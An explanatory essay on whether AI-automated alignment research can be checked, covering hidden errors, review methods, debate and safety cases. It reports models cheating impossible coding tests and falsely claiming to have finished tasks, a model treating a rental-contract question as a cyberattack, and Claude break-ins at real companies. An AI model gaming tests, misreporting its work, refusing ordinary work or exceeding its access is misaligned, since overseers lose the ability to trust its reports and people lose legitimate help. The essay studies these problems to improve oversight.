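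Bowkis and colleagues cite two results from impossible coding tasks as evidence that current models make errors. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing the task 29% of the time, though newer models have since replaced both. The testers could easily catch this misbehavior because they knew the tasks were impossible. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many current errors are relatively easy to catch, but they expect this to change as tasks get harder to verify.

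A direct test would give reviewers human and AI papers with known errors, without saying who wrote which, and compare how many errors they miss in each group. Nobody seems to have done this for alignment research. The result isn't obvious, because agents also leave better records than people. Anthropic's monitors could search the agents' code and written reasoning for signs of cheating. Once somebody has noticed the file-name mistake, a simple script can check for it in every future experiment.

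For now, the claim that AI errors are harder to see rests mainly on argument. The argument from training is the most convincing, because it implies that reviewers will be worst at finding the errors that remain after training.

### Savings that rise while the work gets worse

Hidden errors can make a time comparison misleading even when every recorded number is correct. In the hour-long example, prompting and checking take 25 minutes, and each missed error wastes 600 minutes. Suppose a team switches to a newer model that is right more often but whose mistakes are more plausible, so reviewers catch only 20% of them instead of 70%.

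| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs that are right | 80% | 90% |
| Errors caught per 100 tasks | 14 | 2 |
| Errors missed per 100 tasks | 6 | 8 |
| Recorded time per task | 33.4 minutes | 26.2 minutes |
| Time including missed errors | 69.4 minutes | 74.2 minutes |

The newer model leaves the team about five minutes worse off per task than the older one, because two more errors get through in every 100 tasks. But the number of errors the team catches falls from 14 to two, which looks like a sevenfold improvement, and the saving it measures over an hour of work by hand rises from about 27 minutes per task to 34.

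A team can plant errors to estimate how many its reviewers miss. If reviewers catch 14 of 20 planted errors, their catch rate is about 70%, with a plausible range from 46% to 88%. This takes little effort, but it only measures how well reviewers catch errors that somebody thought to plant. Bowkis and colleagues propose a harder version, in which one team uses an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers and another team tries to find them with AI help. That would test a wider variety of errors, though errors an agent hides on purpose may look different from those it makes by accident.

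A good objection to this picture of misplaced confidence is that researchers will know AI-written work is unreliable, so they may trust it less. A thousand AI papers might then change their minds no more than ten careful human ones. In that case the main harm is wasted effort, because most of the apparent increase in output has little value. But trusting all AI-written work less doesn't tell anyone which papers are wrong, and it is hard to know how much less to trust it when nobody knows the error rate.

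### Tests that are too dangerous to run

In most fields, an error eventually comes to light when somebody builds on the result and it doesn't work. Griffin (2026), in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, explains why alignment might be different. Researchers often have to choose between a safe test and a direct one. Testing a drug on cells in a dish is safe but may not show what it does to a patient. Giving it to a patient does show that, but the patient may die before anyone learns that the drug fails.

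Developers who want an AI system to make money can test it in stages of increasing risk. They can start with a virtual trading account, move to a real one, and then see whether the system can raise a company's value. They can survive several failures along the way and learn from them. They can eventually answer even a vague question, such as whether a research idea is good, by checking whether a model trained using the idea does better on benchmarks.

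The most direct test of a superintelligent system's alignment would be to release it and see whether it causes a catastrophe. Griffin worries that there may be no test that is both reasonably safe and reasonably direct. Developers would have to decide whether to release the system before learning whether their assessment was right.

This part of the argument can't rest on an experiment, because nobody should run that experiment. Its strength depends on how gradually AI improves. One reader replied to Griffin that progress has been rapid but continuous, with smaller gaps between models because companies release them more often. If that continues, each release will test the current methods on a slightly stronger model, and problems may appear while people can still fix them. Claude's break-ins at real companies in 2026 came to light this way, after they happened but before a catastrophe.

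Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the May paper, expects a more abrupt change as models go from human level to superhuman. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit with a podcast, he points out that none of today's data comes from superhuman models. He also describes Sparrow, a chatbot that DeepMind researchers had trained, mostly on factual questions, to avoid racist answers. When they trained it to write poetry too, it readily wrote racist poems. When the interviewer objects that stronger models might generalise better, Irving agrees that they might, but replies that Claude Fable recently treated a question about a rental contract as a cyberattack.

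These anecdotes about ordinary models are weak evidence about superhuman ones, but they do show that good behaviour on one kind of task may not carry over to another. According to Irving, the disagreement is old. When he and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, worked at OpenAI around 2018, Amodei already expected good behaviour to generalise as models grew.

Many small steps also mean many decisions. If developers assess 20 successive models, and each assessment has an independent 1% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous one, the chance of at least one such mistake is 18%. In the plan Bowkis and colleagues describe, the approved model would then help assess its successor.

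A mistake like this outweighs any ordinary saving of time. Suppose AI assistance saves a safety team 10,000 hours but raises the chance of wrongly approving a dangerous model by a tenth of a percentage point. The assistance is worthwhile only if that mistake would do damage equivalent to less than ten million hours of work, about what 5,000 people do in a year. A catastrophe would do far more damage than that, and no team could measure such a small change in risk.

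Doing less research is dangerous too. Carlsmith thinks that if AI speeds up the development of more capable models, human researchers alone probably won't have enough time to make them safe. A fair comparison would therefore include the errors and gaps in a safety assessment that people had to finish without AI, though nobody knows how large that risk is either.

### How much alignment research can people evaluate?

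Carlsmith is more hopeful than Bowkis and colleagues, largely because much alignment research resembles other sciences that people have learned to evaluate. Carlsmith classifies research by what people can use to judge it.

| Kind of research | Example in alignment | How people judge it |
|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | Making a model less sycophantic | By a score |
| Normal science | Working out why a training method changes a model's behaviour | By experiments and predictions, and sometimes by mathematics |
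| Conceptual research | Describing a new threat or planning an overall safety strategy | By thinking and arguing about it |

Normal science includes many fuzzy questions, such as what a result means or which experiment to run next. Physicists and biologists have still made steady progress, because one interpretation usually predicts something that another doesn't, and researchers can test the prediction. Carlsmith thinks people can evaluate most experimental work on alignment in the same way. Companies also have strong financial reasons to solve the problem of unnoticed errors in other sciences, for example to automate the search for a cancer cure, and alignment researchers could borrow their solutions.

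Conceptual research has a much weaker record. Philosophers and futurists can argue for decades without an experiment that settles the matter. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can build an alignment MVP without major conceptual advances. Automated researchers could then run many experiments on ways to evaluate conceptual work, including experiments on how models generalise from tasks people can check to tasks they can't.

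But Carlsmith concedes that a safety case is at least partly conceptual, because somebody has to combine different kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk. The disagreement with Bowkis and colleagues is therefore smaller than it first looks. Experiments can show whether each of the ten papers is right about the models it studied, but they help much less in judging how much the papers together reveal about an unreleased model.

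Chen and colleagues reply to Bowkis and colleagues by starting with the easiest part of the problem. They test fixes for failures such as deception and sycophancy on benchmarks chosen in advance, so a persuasive but mistaken write-up can't change the result. This is a good reason to automate such work first, as is their agents' success on all ten failures.

People still have to make the difficult judgement of whether the benchmarks measure what matters. Chen and colleagues don't claim that their results extend to research that is hard to supervise. They also note that a new or rare failure has no benchmark for an agent to work on, and that some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, too long for the 30-minute training runs they used. Safety research could then improve more slowly than capabilities research, where feedback is easier to get. Chen and colleagues suggest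 training a model on the history of earlier AI systems to predict which failures the next one will have, so that people can build the tests in time. Nobody yet knows how well such predictions would work.

### Can people check the judgement in parts?

Another response is to break a difficult judgement into smaller ones that people can check. This helped OSVerify catch more errors in proofs. A proof is valid if every step is valid, but a safety assessment can be wrong even when a reviewer has correctly approved every part. Someone who checks the ten papers one at a time will find nothing wrong and could still estimate the risk at 0.02% instead of 2.5%.

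Some of the parts will be fuzzy too. For example, a reviewer might have to decide how relevant an experiment on a small, deliberately misaligned model is to the much larger model the company wants to release. Bowkis and colleagues think splitting still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but whether that holds for alignment research is an open question.

They suggest using a Bayesian network, a tool from safety engineering, to map how pieces of evidence depend on each other. This would correct the ten-paper calculation if somebody noticed the shared theory and included it in the network. They also propose having an agent condense a large collection of papers into a few new ones. A second agent would try to predict the original conclusions from the new papers alone, to test how much information those papers had kept. People would have much less to read, but a good condensed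 version could also preserve a shared mistake.

Debate between two AI systems also splits up the judgement, because the honest side only has to point to the exact step where the other goes wrong. Researchers at OpenAI tried this with people as the debaters. Irving told 80,000 Hours that the debaters argued over physics questions in front of a judge who hadn't seen the problem. The dishonest debater could win by giving a long, complicated argument with an error that neither debater could locate, then saying that if there were a flaw, the opponent should be able to find it.

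The researchers had found and fixed other weaknesses in their rules but couldn't fix this one, and Irving says there is still no good solution. This is the clearest experimental example of an error that neither the author nor the reviewer can locate. It supports the claim that such errors exist, but everyone involved was human, so it doesn't show that AI makes them more common. Tests with current models can't yet show how well long debates work, because the models' accuracy drops sharply after a few turns.

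Irving and his coauthor Jacob Pfau have since helped found Resolution, a nonprofit that launched in June 2026 and is investing heavily in automated alignment research. It plans to use theory and experiments as separate filters for false progress. If each filter independently let through 30% of wrong results, 9% would pass both. But if the proofs and experiments relied on the same bad definition of honesty, a wrong result could pass both as easily as one.

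Resolution's founders say that their proofs will cover only simplified settings and that some mistakes will be very hard to catch. They aren't confident that automation will work in time. Resolution has since received a $160 million grant, $52 million of which depends on its hiring and computing needs. It says it will use the money either to make progress or to find evidence of why alignment is hard.

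Some of the missing evidence would be far easier to gather. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving non-experts research tasks that specialists can check reliably, then measuring how much different review methods help them. Researchers could then use the specialists' answers to identify errors that both the AI and the non-expert missed, which nobody can count in ordinary research. Repeating the test with human-written work would show whether the AI's errors are harder to see than human ones.
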